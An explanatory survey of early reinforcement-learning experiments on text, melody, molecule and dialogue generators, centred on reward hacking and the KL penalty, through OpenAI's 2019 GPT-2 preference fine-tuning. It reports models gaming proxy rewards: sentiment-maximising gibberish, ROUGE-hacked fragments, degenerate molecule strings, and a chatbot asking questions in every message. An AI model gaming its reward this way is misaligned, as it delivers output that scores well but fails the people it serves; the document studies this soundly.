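# Early positive-sentiment reward experiments on language models: reward hacking and the KL penalty

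## Language models, rewards and KL divergence

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Between 2016 and 2019, several research groups applied it to text generators, and some scored the text by how positive it was or how positively a user replied to it. The models reached high scores, but often with text that nobody wanted. To limit this, researchers usually penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour. This is called the KL penalty because it measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Developers later trained chat assistants in the same way, using human preferences instead of sentiment.

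*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the plainest cases of reward hacking. The researchers trained OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive tone, using a classifier of product reviews to score the continuations. In one run without the KL penalty, the continuations were gibberish, mostly the same few words repeated, but their mean score was about +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive.

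### A language model as a policy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a probability distribution over all possible continuations of a prompt. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it and repeats. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the model to assign high probability to text that people wrote.

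*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) described text generation in reinforcement learning terms. The language model is the *policy*, which assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Choosing the next word is an *action*. When the text is complete, the model receives a *reward*, a single number computed from the prompt and the output. The goal of training is to increase the average reward.

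The early experiments built on REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. In each training step, the policy generates a sample, and a scoring program computes its reward and compares it with a baseline, such as the average reward of other samples for the same prompt. The update makes every token in the sample slightly more likely if the reward is above the baseline and slightly less likely if it is below. For example, suppose the prompt is "The film was" and the only continuations are "wonderful", with a reward of 1, and "dull", with a reward of 0. If each starts with probability 0.5, each round of sampling shifts some probability towards "wonderful". The method doesn't require correct answers, and any program that returns a number can do the scoring.

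With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>40</sup> possible ten-word sequences, and a policy that began by choosing words at random would almost never produce a good one. Ranzato and colleagues therefore started from a model already trained on human text and let it depart gradually. The sentiment experiments began the same way. A frozen copy of the starting model, the *reference model*, later serves as the baseline for measuring the policy's drift.

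The reward itself does not keep the policy near that point. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that if training fully maximizes average reward, the policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on the few that tie for first place. In the film example, the policy would write "wonderful" every time. This happens even if the reward captures human wishes perfectly, because any probability left on the second-best text lowers the average. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from the problem of a faulty reward.

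In practice, collapse and reward hacking occur together. The reward is nearly always a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that stands in for what people want but can differ from it. A model that collapsed under a perfect reward would repeat one excellent text, but the text that scores highest under a proxy may be one that no reader would choose. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy finds such a text.

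### BLEU and ROUGE as rewards

The first automatic rewards for neural text generators were existing evaluation scores. BLEU, the standard score for translation, measures how many of the one- to four-word sequences in a machine translation also occur in a human translation, with a deduction for brevity. ROUGE similarly compares a machine summary with a human one; the variant ROUGE-2 measures the share of adjacent word pairs in the human summary that also occur in the machine summary. Ranzato and colleagues trained models directly on both scores, and these models did better on the same metrics than models trained only to predict the next word.

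In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Google's translation team trained its model with reinforcement learning, using as the reward a close variant of BLEU that scores single sentences. For English to French, this training raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average human rating, on a scale from 0 to 6, went from 4.46 to 4.44. This is weak evidence that BLEU had stopped tracking translation quality, because the comparison covered only 500 sentences and the gain in BLEU was small. The team offered both points as possible explanations for the ratings, but still left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data.

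The evidence from summarization is much stronger. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model on human-written summaries of news articles, then trained it further with a version of ROUGE as its only reward. ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words, rose from 38.30 to 41.16. For each of 100 articles, five raters scored the summaries from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written them. Readability fell from 6.76 to 4.18, and relevance from 7.14 to 6.32. For an article about a Formula One race, the reward-trained summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 for the model without the reward, but it broke down into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." These fragments share words with the human summary, and ROUGE-1 does not measure whether they are sentences.

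Paulus and colleagues concluded that optimizing a single metric such as ROUGE "can be detrimental to the model quality", a warning that Ziegler and colleagues quoted two years later when they argued for learning rewards from people. Paulus and colleagues instead trained on a weighted mix of the ROUGE reward and the ordinary objective of predicting the human-written summary. Readability rose to 7.04, higher than for the model trained without the ROUGE reward, while ROUGE-1 fell by 1.3 points. The second objective pulled the model back towards the way people write, but it required a human-written summary for every article, whereas the KL penalty needs only the frozen reference model.

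### Sentiment as a reward

BLEU and ROUGE also need a human-written answer for every prompt, which open-ended writing doesn't have. A sentiment score can be computed from the text alone. Training data for a sentiment classifier is also easy to collect, because people who review films or products usually attach a rating. *Thumbs up?*, an early study of sentiment classification by Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan, used a program to extract star ratings from film reviews, so nothing had to be labelled by hand.

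Their results also show that a classifier may need little of the information in a text. Their best system recorded hardly more than which words occurred in a review, without their order or frequency, yet it sorted 82.9% of reviews correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Shuffling the words of a favourable review would barely change how such a system classified it. The 2019 classifier was a modern neural network that can take word order into account, but it was still trained to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, which does little to teach a network to score nonsense lower.

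The raw output of such a classifier is a number called the *log odds*: the natural logarithm of the probability that the text is positive divided by the probability that it is negative. Writing z for the log odds and p for the probability of "positive",

z = ln(p / (1 − p)), and so p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>).

A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, +2 means about 88% and +4 means about 98%. The gibberish run's score of +8.0 means odds of e<sup>8</sup>, or roughly 2,981 to 1, which is a probability of 99.97%.

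Ziegler and colleagues used the log odds as the reward. Log odds have no upper limit, while probability flattens out as it nears 100%. Moving a text from +4 to +8 doubles the reward but adds less than two percentage points of probability, so a policy still gains by making the text more extreme long after any reader would have called it positive. The classifier also had only two classes, positive and negative, with no third class for strings that are not reviews, or not language. A figure of 99.97% is therefore the probability that a text is a positive review, assuming it is either a positive or a negative one.

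Language models also seemed to learn sentiment without being trained to, which was another reason to expect it to be an easy target. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network for a month on 82 million Amazon reviews, only to predict the next character. They then fitted a simple classifier to the network's internal state. It reached 91.8% accuracy on a standard set of film-review sentences, compared with a previous best of 90.2%. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier needed 11 labelled examples to match one established system and 232 to match the previous best, while both of those systems had trained on 6,920.

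Almost all of this information was in one of the network's 4,096 internal units. A classifier using that unit alone labelled 92.30% of a set of longer film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096. When Radford and colleagues held the unit at a fixed value while the network generated text, it wrote mostly favourable or mostly unfavourable reviews, depending on the value. Reviews written with the unit set to negative sometimes contained praise, possibly because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones. If pretraining already produces a representation of sentiment, a reward for positive text only has to strengthen it. Ziegler and colleagues suggested a link of this kind when they found that their style tasks needed very little human data.

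Radford and colleagues also cautioned that the learned representation depends heavily on its training text. On reviews of local businesses, where hospitality and location matter more than they do for products, accuracy improved by little more than one percentage point as the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold. OpenAI added that the model struggled more the less a text resembled a review. The 2019 classifier was a different network, so the finding applies to it only by analogy, but it had also learned from Amazon reviews and was used to score continuations of passages from books. It was therefore working outside its training data before the policy had changed, and each update could move the text further from that data.

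### Measuring drift

KL divergence puts a number on that movement. Write π for the policy and ρ for the reference model. For a given prompt, the divergence of the policy from the reference is

KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / ρ(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible continuations y. Put as a procedure: draw continuations from the policy, take for each one the logarithm of how many times likelier it is under the policy than under the reference, and average. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

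Return to "The film was". The reference model gives "wonderful" and "dull" 0.5 each, and training has moved the policy to 0.9 and 0.1. Then

KL(π, ρ) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats.

Swapping the two models gives a different answer:

KL(ρ, π) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.294 + 0.805 ≈ 0.51 nats.

The KL penalty uses the direction KL(π, ρ), which averages over text the policy writes. This is convenient because reinforcement learning already samples from the policy, and both models can assign a probability to each sample. Korbak and colleagues point out that ordinary supervised training minimizes a divergence in the other direction, averaged over the human-written data.

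The two directions differ most at the extremes. If the policy stops writing "dull" altogether, KL(π, ρ) rises only to ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while KL(ρ, π) becomes infinite. The penalty is therefore fairly small for a policy that stops writing some of what the reference model would write, but large for one that often writes what the reference model would almost never write. If the reference model gives a text zero probability, any policy that gives it a positive probability has an infinite penalty, which no finite reward can offset.

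For longer texts, the logarithms add up token by token. The continuations in the 2019 sentiment experiments were 24 tokens long. Suppose a policy always produces one fixed 24-token string, and the reference model would have given each token a probability of one in a thousand. The divergence is then 24 × ln 1000, or about 166 nats. When Ziegler and colleagues trained on human judgments of sentiment, they steered the divergence towards 10 nats. A target that low rules out the fixed string however high its reward, but only because the string is improbable under the reference model. Dull or evasive sentences that the reference model produces very often add almost nothing to the divergence.

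## Penalizing drift from a pretrained model: melodies, molecules and dialogue, 2016 to 2019

Penalizing a policy for its KL divergence comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering a system, such as a robot arm, as efficiently as possible. Control theorists adopted the penalty because it made hard problems easier to solve. Natasha Jaques and colleagues at Google applied it to generative neural networks in 2016 because they had written their rewards by hand and did not trust them to cover everything that mattered.

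### KL control

The basic version comes from Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2007). Left alone, a system moves between states at random with known probabilities. A controller can change these probabilities but cannot make an impossible move possible. Each state has a cost, and there is also a control cost, which is the KL divergence of the controller's chosen probabilities from the undisturbed ones. The aim is to minimize the total cost. With this control cost, the best probabilities follow from an exact formula and the central equation becomes linear, so a computer can solve it quickly.

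The control cost also rules out a trivial answer. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012), by Dvijotham and Todorov, explains that a controller that could set the probabilities without this cost would always go to the lowest-cost state. Korbak and colleagues later described the same collapse in language models.

Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, named this class of problems KL control. In one of their examples, a tower of four blocks stands at one position on a ring of four, and the task is to rebuild it on the opposite side by moving one block one step at a time. Going left around the ring is as good as going right, so a controller that only counted moves could start to the left every time. The KL solution gives the two directions equal probability, because favouring one would add divergence without lowering any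 other cost.

For text, the state is the words written so far, and the move is the next token. The pretrained model supplies the undisturbed probabilities, and the goal is a high reward instead of a low cost.

*Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* (Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar, 2010) developed a method in which each round of training penalizes divergence from the previous round's policy. This keeps every step small, but the policy can still move a long way over many rounds. Jaques and colleagues borrowed much of the mathematics but used the pretrained network as the reference throughout training.

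### Sequence Tutor

Their first application was music. Magenta, a Google project on machine-generated art and music, had trained a network on 30,000 songs to write melodies one note at a time. Its melodies wandered and often got stuck on a single note. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) turned advice from a textbook on eighteenth-century counterpoint into a reward. A melody scored well if it stayed in key, began on the key's home note, moved back after a large leap, and did not repeat a note more than four times in a row.

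Nobody on the team thought that these rules defined good music. In Magenta's *tuning recurrent networks with reinforcement learning* (2016), a blog post about the work, Jaques explained that the network had to avoid "learning a simple composition that can easily exploit these rewards". Earlier projects, including that of Ranzato and colleagues, had used a pretrained model as the starting point and then let reinforcement learning overwrite it. Sequence Tutor kept a frozen copy of the melody network, which supplied the original probability of every note throughout training. With π for the policy and ρ for this reference model, training maximized

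average reward / c − KL(π, ρ),

where c is a constant that the researchers chose. Multiplying everything by c does not change which policy is best, so the objective is equivalent to the average reward minus c times the divergence. The constant therefore does the work of the weight that later papers call β. OpenAI's researchers used the same kind of penalty in their 2019 experiments.

### The two parts of the penalty

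Splitting the logarithm in the definition of KL divergence gives

−KL(π, ρ) = average of ln ρ(y) + average of −ln π(y),

with both averages taken over outputs y that the policy writes. The first part is higher when the policy writes things that the reference model considers likely. The second is the policy's *entropy*, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over many outputs.

The team's simplest version used only the first part, adding ln ρ to the reward. This leads to a deterministic policy, one that always makes the same choice in the same situation. Suppose there are only two notes, C and G, with equal reward, and the reference model plays C with probability 0.6 and G with probability 0.4. A policy that copies these probabilities gets an average ln ρ of about −0.67. A policy that always plays C gets a higher average, ln 0.6, or about −0.51. The term meant to keep the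 policy close to the reference model therefore leads it to drop G altogether.

Including the entropy reverses the ranking. The copying policy's entropy of about 0.67 raises its total to exactly 0, while the policy that always plays C has zero entropy and stays at −0.51. More generally, without the entropy term each melody has a fixed score, its ln ρ plus its reward divided by c, so the policy collapses onto the highest-scoring melody, just as it would under a reward alone. The entropy term prevents this by lowering a melody's score as the policy writes that melody more often.

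Rawlik and colleagues had already proved a related result for control problems. When policies must be deterministic, minimizing the KL objective is the same as minimizing the ordinary cost minus the logarithm of the reference probability. The simple version of Sequence Tutor therefore uses the right penalty for a deterministic policy, but a generator of melodies or text needs to produce varied output.

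Jaques and colleagues found a practical way around this. They trained the simple version with Q-learning, in which the network estimates the total reward that will follow each possible next note. The policy normally takes the note with the highest estimate, but after training they instead drew notes at random, with higher-valued notes more likely. They also built two versions with the entropy term in the objective, called Ψ-learning and G-learning. When listeners compared the results, the simple version and Ψ-learning did not differ significantly. The argument for the full penalty is sound, but the experiment did not show an audible benefit, perhaps because random sampling had already restored much of the variety.

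### What happened to the melodies

The researchers generated 100,000 melodies from each model. In the original network's melodies, 63.3% of notes belonged to an excessively repeated stretch. After reinforcement learning, that share was between 0.0% and 0.03% for all three versions. Excessive repetition also carried the heaviest penalty, −100 for each offending note. By contrast, a melody earned only 3 points for having a single highest and a single lowest note, and the share of melodies with a single highest note fell from 64.7% to 56.4% in the simple version. In 192 paired comparisons, listeners significantly preferred all three versions to the original.

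The team also trained a network on the music rules alone, to see what the frozen copy contributed. It started from the same pretrained weights, but by the end of training its notes had an average log probability of −3.65 under the original network. That corresponds to a probability of about 0.026 per note, the same as choosing at random among the 38 available actions. The three versions that used the frozen copy stayed well above this level, even after three million training steps.

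The reward-only network's notes were as improbable under the original network as random notes, though it was not necessarily playing at random. Listeners did not rate its melodies, so the comparison measures how far a policy drifts without a penalty, but not how bad the drift sounds.

A penalty on drift preserves the reference model's flaws as well as its strengths, so staying close to that model did not guarantee quality. Melodies from the G-learning version had the highest probability under the original network, but listeners liked them less than those from the other two versions. The G-learning melodies contained runs of repeated notes, which Jaques and colleagues attributed to the original network's strong tendency toward repetition.

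### Molecules that exploited the reward

The second test of Sequence Tutor was designing drug-like molecules. Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters, such as CN(CC(=O)O)C(=N)N for creatine. Jaques and colleagues trained a network to produce such strings, but only about 30% described a possible molecule. They then built a reward from several measures, including whether the string was valid, how easily a chemist could make the molecule, a general score for drug-likeness, and logP, which measures how readily a molecule dissolves in an oily liquid compared with water.

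The network learned two ways to exploit this reward. It could write the single letter N, the string for ammonia, over and over, or it could write a long chain of carbon atoms (CCCCC...), which has an unrealistically high logP. Both are valid strings, but neither is a useful drug candidate. The team added penalties to the reward for any string shorter than the shortest in the training data and for any run of carbon atoms longer than the longest there. They trained the final model with both this revised reward and the KL penalty.

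The paper does not specify whether the KL penalty was active when the network found the two exploits, so the exploits are not clear evidence that the penalty failed. The final results are more informative because both safeguards were in place. The share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, and average logP rose from 2.07 to 4.21. Average drug-likeness, which was also part of the reward, fell from 0.678 to 0.417. The model had shifted towards simple, carbon-rich molecules.

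Jaques and colleagues gave two reasons for this. Simple strings are more likely to be valid and to score well on logP and ease of synthesis, and carbon was already very common in the original network's output. The second means that extra carbon atoms add little to the divergence penalty, just as dull sentences add little in text. The researchers suggested rewarding drug-likeness more and using knowledge of chemistry to make further changes to the reward.

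### A chatbot rewarded by its users' replies

Jaques next applied the penalty to conversation, with a team based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) rewarded a chatbot for the reactions it got from people. The team's website hosted more than 40 chatbots trained on film dialogue and Reddit conversations, and over several months they collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's response. The new policy learned from this fixed record without talking to anyone during training. This method, called offline or batch reinforcement learning, let the team test a bot before releasing it.

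The reward had seven parts with roughly equal weights. Two of them concerned the sentiment of the user's messages: how positive the reply was, and whether the most positive point of the conversation came after the most negative one. The team measured sentiment with DeepMoji, a network trained on Twitter posts to predict which of 64 emojis would accompany a text, and gave each emoji a weight by hand. The other parts were

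- how often the user typed "ha";
- how many words the user wrote;
- how long the conversation lasted;
- how close the bot's response was in meaning to the user's message; and
- whether the bot asked a question.

The question reward was the easiest to exploit. A response earned half a point for containing a word such as "what" or "where" and another half for a question mark, regardless of what the user did next.

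The version without a KL penalty, called Batch Q, asked a question in every message and always used the maximum length of 30 tokens. When a user greeted it, its response began "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting". Its next message ended "you are so good for you... you are so good", and when the user thanked it, it returned to the wording of its first response. During training, its divergence from the original model rose quickly and kept rising.

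Reward hacking explains the questions, but probably not all of the nonsense. Q-learning depends on estimates of future reward, and these can be far too high for responses missing from the data. A policy that talks to people during training would try such a response, get a poor result and lower its estimate, but an offline policy cannot correct the error this way. None of the seven rewards increased with the length of the bot's own messages, so the rambling may well have come from these estimation errors. The KL penalty helps with both problems because it makes ordinary language more likely and keeps the policy near responses that appear in the data. The comparison with Batch Q cannot separate these two effects.

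With the penalty, the bot wrote plausible if slightly odd sentences, and its tone became cheerful and polite. Its reply to one casual greeting included "i'm so happy that you're not alone". Laughter was so rare that only bots with the penalty got any. The bot trained solely to make users laugh became the most supportive and cheerful of the group.

Ninety people recruited online gave 718 ratings of the bots, each after at least three exchanges. They scored quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7, so the total could range from 5 to 35. Batch Q received 11.91, and the best version with the penalty received 14.67. Batch Q's five published scores add up to 10.92, so the real gap may be larger. Taken together, the bots with the penalty scored higher than those without it, and the difference was statistically significant.

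The team then trained several bots with the KL penalty, each on a single reward. The bot rewarded for positive sentiment in the user's reply had the highest total, 15.40. The bot rewarded for asking questions came second with 14.71, a difference well within the margin of error. Users could also click to approve or disapprove of a response, but a bot trained on these votes reached only 13.00. Jaques and colleagues argued that people voted too rarely for the votes to be a good training signal, whereas every reply carries some sentiment.

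### The original model's ratings

All of these comparisons are between bots trained with reinforcement learning. In a footnote, Jaques and colleagues also compared these bots with the model the bots had started from. The trained bots drew more positive reactions from users but did not get better quality ratings. The researchers attributed this to rewards that did not fully cover what makes a good conversation.

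The footnote gave no figures, but *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) reprinted the 2019 ratings with the original model added. The original model's total was 18.59, almost four points above the best bot trained on the combined reward and more than three above the bot trained on user sentiment alone. Reinforcement learning without a penalty had therefore lowered the model's total by more than six points, and the penalty recovered less than half of that loss.

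Diversity fell from 4.66 to 2.82, which was almost half of the remaining loss. Quality, relatedness and fluency each fell by 0.6 to 0.8 points. Empathy barely changed, from 3.45 to 3.47. The follow-up paper suggested that the bots had settled on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards in a fairly small dataset.

### Rewarding the bot's own positivity

In the 2019 dialogue study, the sentiment reward depended on what the user wrote. A simpler alternative is to reward the bot for sounding positive itself. *HappyBot* (Shin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches. One bot was rewarded for the sentiment of its own response, and another for the sentiment that a second network predicted in the user's next message. Both bots kept training on human-written responses as well as on the reward, instead of using a KL penalty. Paulus and colleagues had used the same kind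 of mixture for summaries.

Shin and colleagues reported no gibberish. Fluency, rated from 1 to 5, was 2.97 for the bot without a reward, 3.14 for the one rewarded for its own sentiment and 3.33 for the one rewarded for the predicted reaction. The mistakes they showed were in tone. When a person described freezing when their turn came to board a roller coaster, the bot rewarded for its own sentiment answered, "That sounds like a lot of fun!" The bot without a reward made much the same mistake, so the reward did not create it, but rewarding cheerful responses does not train a bot to correct it. The bot rewarded for the predicted reaction answered, "I bet you were scared."

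The 2020 follow-up by Jaques and colleagues tested the two kinds of reward with the KL penalty. It used a larger record of 45,179 message pairs and a simpler original model. 80 new participants gave 600 ratings. The table compares the total ratings in the two studies. All the bots trained on a single reward had the penalty.

| Training | 2019 ratings | 2020 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no reinforcement learning | 18.59 | 16.03 |
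| Combined reward, no KL penalty (Batch Q) | 11.91 | 8.70 |
| Combined reward, KL penalty (Ψ-learning) | 14.67 | 11.30 |
| User's sentiment only | 15.40 | 14.40 |
| Asking questions only | 14.71 | 14.05 |
| User's votes only | 13.00 | 14.53 |
| Avoiding repetition only | not tested | 15.48 |
| Bot's own sentiment only | not tested | 12.05 |

Rewarding the bot's own sentiment gave the lowest total of the eight single rewards in the 2020 study. Diversity was again the weak point, at 1.88 compared with 4.05 for the original model. The best single reward discouraged the bot from repeating itself, but even that bot did not score above the original model.

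The team had checked 30 possible rewards against users' votes in the recorded conversations and kept those that were higher for responses people had approved of, including the bot's own sentiment. Positive sentiment was a reasonable sign of a good response from bots that had not been trained to be positive, but it became unreliable once a bot was trained to produce it. Users' visible reactions did not reveal the problem either, since the bot rewarded for its own sentiment scored highest of the eight on the study's combined measure of positive reactions, such as laughter and positive sentiment in replies.

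## OpenAI's 2019 experiments with positive continuations

In the dialogue studies, rewarding a chatbot for its own positivity worked poorly, but those studies did not train a second bot on people's judgments of how positive its text was. Ziegler and colleagues made that kind of comparison by training GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction in a positive tone, using two different rewards in separate experiments.

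The first experiment used the review classifier's log odds as the reward, called the *mock sentiment reward*. The classifier replaced human labelers so that the researchers could test their training method against a reward they could compute exactly. The gibberish run that scored +8.0 came from this experiment. In the second experiment, people read several continuations and chose the most "positive and happy" one. This produced the paper's best-known success, a model that labelers preferred to the original 88% of the time.

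### The model and the task

The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Before any reinforcement learning, the team trained it further to predict text from BookCorpus, a large collection of books, mostly fiction. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, counted 7,185 different books in the collection, all self-published on Smashwords. Romance accounted for 26.1% of the files and fantasy for 13.6%.

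Each prompt was an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens, and the policy continued it for 24 tokens, or about one or two sentences. In the experiment with human labelers, the excerpts started and ended with a period. The researchers cut each continuation at a period between its 16th and 24th tokens so that labelers would see something like a complete sentence. During training, a continuation with no period in that range received a fixed reward of −1.

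The team also sharpened the model's probabilities to improve the quality of its samples, by setting a parameter called temperature to 0.7. At that temperature, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for two possible tokens become about 0.88 and 0.12. The sharpened model served as the reference model. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reproduced the training, reports that in an informal test without the temperature adjustment, the divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

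### Learning a reward from choices

Policy training ran for 2 million episodes, each with one prompt and one continuation. The main human-trained models used only 5,000 human choices, or one for every 400 episodes. The team therefore trained a *reward model*, a network that predicts which continuation people would choose, and used it to score the continuation in every episode.

For each prompt, a labeler saw four continuations and chose the best. Showing four at once made better use of the time spent reading the prompt. An earlier version asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as the policy's writing changed.

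The reward model started as a copy of the reference model with a new final layer, which produced a single number r from the prompt and continuation together. The four numbers for a prompt give a probability for each possible choice. If the labeler chose continuation b, its probability is

P(b) = exp(r<sub>b</sub>) / (exp(r<sub>1</sub>) + exp(r<sub>2</sub>) + exp(r<sub>3</sub>) + exp(r<sub>4</sub>)).

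Training adjusts the network to make the labelers' choices more probable by minimizing −ln P(b). Suppose all four continuations start with a reward of 0. Each then has a probability of 0.25, and the loss is 1.39. If training raises the chosen continuation's reward to 1, its probability becomes 0.48 and the loss falls to 0.74.

The paper prints this loss without the minus sign. Minimizing the printed version would teach the network to give the lowest rewards to the continuations people liked. This must be a misprint, because the resulting policies wrote text that labelers strongly preferred.

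Adding the same amount to all four rewards doesn't change the probabilities, so the choices alone don't determine which reward counts as zero. The researchers rescaled the output so that the reference model's continuations had an average reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward of −1 for a missing period was therefore one standard deviation below the reference model's average.

Ziegler and colleagues also tried to combine the reward model and the policy in one network, hoping that the reward model would become harder to exploit as the policy improved. They couldn't make this work because they had at most 60,000 labels for training the reward model but 2 million episodes for training the policy. Keeping both performing well meant repeating the labels many times, which led to overfitting.

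### Training the policy with PPO

OpenAI trained the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a 2017 algorithm that builds on the idea behind REINFORCE. Basic REINFORCE needs a new batch of samples for every update. PPO makes several updates from the same batch, but limits how much they can change the policy.

Besides training the network to write, PPO trains it to predict the final reward from the text so far. A token gets credit if the result was better than predicted and blame if it was worse. For each token, PPO compares the current probability with the probability when the policy wrote it. Once a credited token has become 20% more likely, or a blamed token 20% less likely, the batch provides no incentive to push its probability further in that direction.

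Each batch contained 1,024 continuations, and the algorithm went through it four times. Two million episodes therefore took about 1,950 batches and 7,800 updates.

The 20% limit starts afresh with each batch, so the policy can still move a long way over a whole run, as it could with the step-by-step penalty of Rawlik and colleagues. To limit the total movement, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted the KL penalty from the reward:

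R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ).

Here x is the prompt and y is the continuation, while π and ρ are again the policy and the reference model.

The program calculates the penalty one token at a time. In an example from Hugging Face, the prompt is "usually" and the continuation is ", he would", which has three tokens:

| Token | Log probability, reference model | Log probability, policy | Difference |
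|---|---|---|---|
| , | −3.32 | −3.65 | −0.33 |
| he | −5.00 | −5.04 | −0.04 |
| would | −3.87 | −3.23 | +0.64 |

The differences add up to about 0.26. If β is 0.15, the penalty is about 0.04, and a reward of 0.40 falls to 0.36. The whole penalty comes from "would", which the policy has made more likely. The comma and "he" have become less likely, so they reduce the penalty slightly.

The KL penalty also helped define the task in these experiments. Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to judge only the style of a continuation, and relied on the penalty to make it coherent and relevant to the prompt. The human labels therefore did not directly train the reward model to prefer text that made sense.

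### Adjusting the weight of the penalty

Two runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences from the reference model. That made them hard to compare, because one policy could have a higher reward simply because it had drifted further. For the style tasks, the team chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β during training:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

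new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

Suppose the target is 10 nats, β is 0.15 and the measured divergence is 15 nats. The relative error is 0.5, which the controller clips to 0.2. The new β is 0.15 × 1.02 = 0.153, which penalizes further drift slightly more. If the divergence were 5 nats instead, β would fall to 0.147. At 2% per update, doubling β takes about 35 updates.

In the human experiments, the KL target was 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for a parallel task in which labelers chose the most "vividly descriptive" continuation. Spread evenly over 24 tokens, 10 nats is about 0.42 per token, so a typical token is about 1.5 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. These ratios multiply across tokens, so a typical whole continuation is e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, times as likely.

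A target therefore only makes sense for a particular length of text. In *Preference learning for ABC music generation*, gwern (2019) adapted OpenAI's code to write Irish tunes of 256 tokens and raised the target from 6 to 25 nats. The target per token fell from 0.25 to about 0.10 nats.

The controller pushes the divergence toward the target from both directions. If the policy stays too close to the reference model, β keeps falling until the policy moves further away. The divergence can still rise well above the target. In Hugging Face's reproduction, a standard version of the optimizer, the routine that updates the network after each batch, made overly large early updates. In one sentiment run with a larger GPT-2 model and a target of 6 nats, the divergence reached 17.5. The controller changes β by at most 2% at a time, so it cannot quickly stop such a jump.

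PyTorch, a widely used software library, implements the method as *AdaptiveKLController*, but *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that most recent PPO implementations no longer use it. That study used a fixed β of 0.05, or 0.0325 with its larger reward models, on the grounds that better reward models are harder to overoptimize.

### The classifier as a simulated labeler

The mock-reward experiment measured how many choices the method needed to recover a reward that the researchers already knew. This reward was the score from a classifier, a small network trained on equal numbers of positive and negative Amazon reviews. Whenever the method called for a human choice, the program picked the continuation with the highest score. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train a policy.

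The team compared this policy with one trained directly on the classifier's score. They used a small GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, a target of 8 nats and five random seeds. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, the indirect method reached nearly the same classifier score as direct training. The indirect method sometimes improved faster early in training.

A record of which text is best can therefore replace the score, even though it doesn't show how much better that text was than the others. The test was easy in one respect, because the simulated labeler always applied the same standard and never made a mistake.

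Ziegler and colleagues knew the reward function, so they could also estimate the best average score possible at a given divergence. After 2 million episodes, the policies still scored well below that estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap. Policies that diverged further from the original model got higher scores but wrote less natural text. The researchers could not choose a limit, such as 8 nats, from the score alone, so they had to judge the trade-off by reading samples.

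### What people preferred

For the second experiment, the company Scale AI recruited labelers and managed their work. Their instructions were to consider the moods of the characters, the narrator, and the events, and to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. The labelers also learned from about 50 comparisons that the researchers had labeled.

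The team evaluated the trained models on 1,024 excerpts held back from training. For each excerpt, three labelers saw two continuations from each of two models, in random order, and chose the best of the four. The model favoured by the majority won that excerpt. The table shows the results for the model trained on 5,000 choices between continuations from the reference model.

| Opponent | Sentiment: wins–losses | Descriptiveness: wins–losses |
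|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 88%–12% | 86%–14% |
| Model trained on the review classifier | 77%–23% | not tested |
| Model trained on 20,000 choices | 48%–52% | 47%–53% |
| Model trained on 5,000 choices collected during training | 50%–50% | 48%–52% |

The paper's introduction gives 86% for the first sentiment comparison, but the results table and OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), both give 88%. The 86% is probably the descriptiveness figure, used by mistake.

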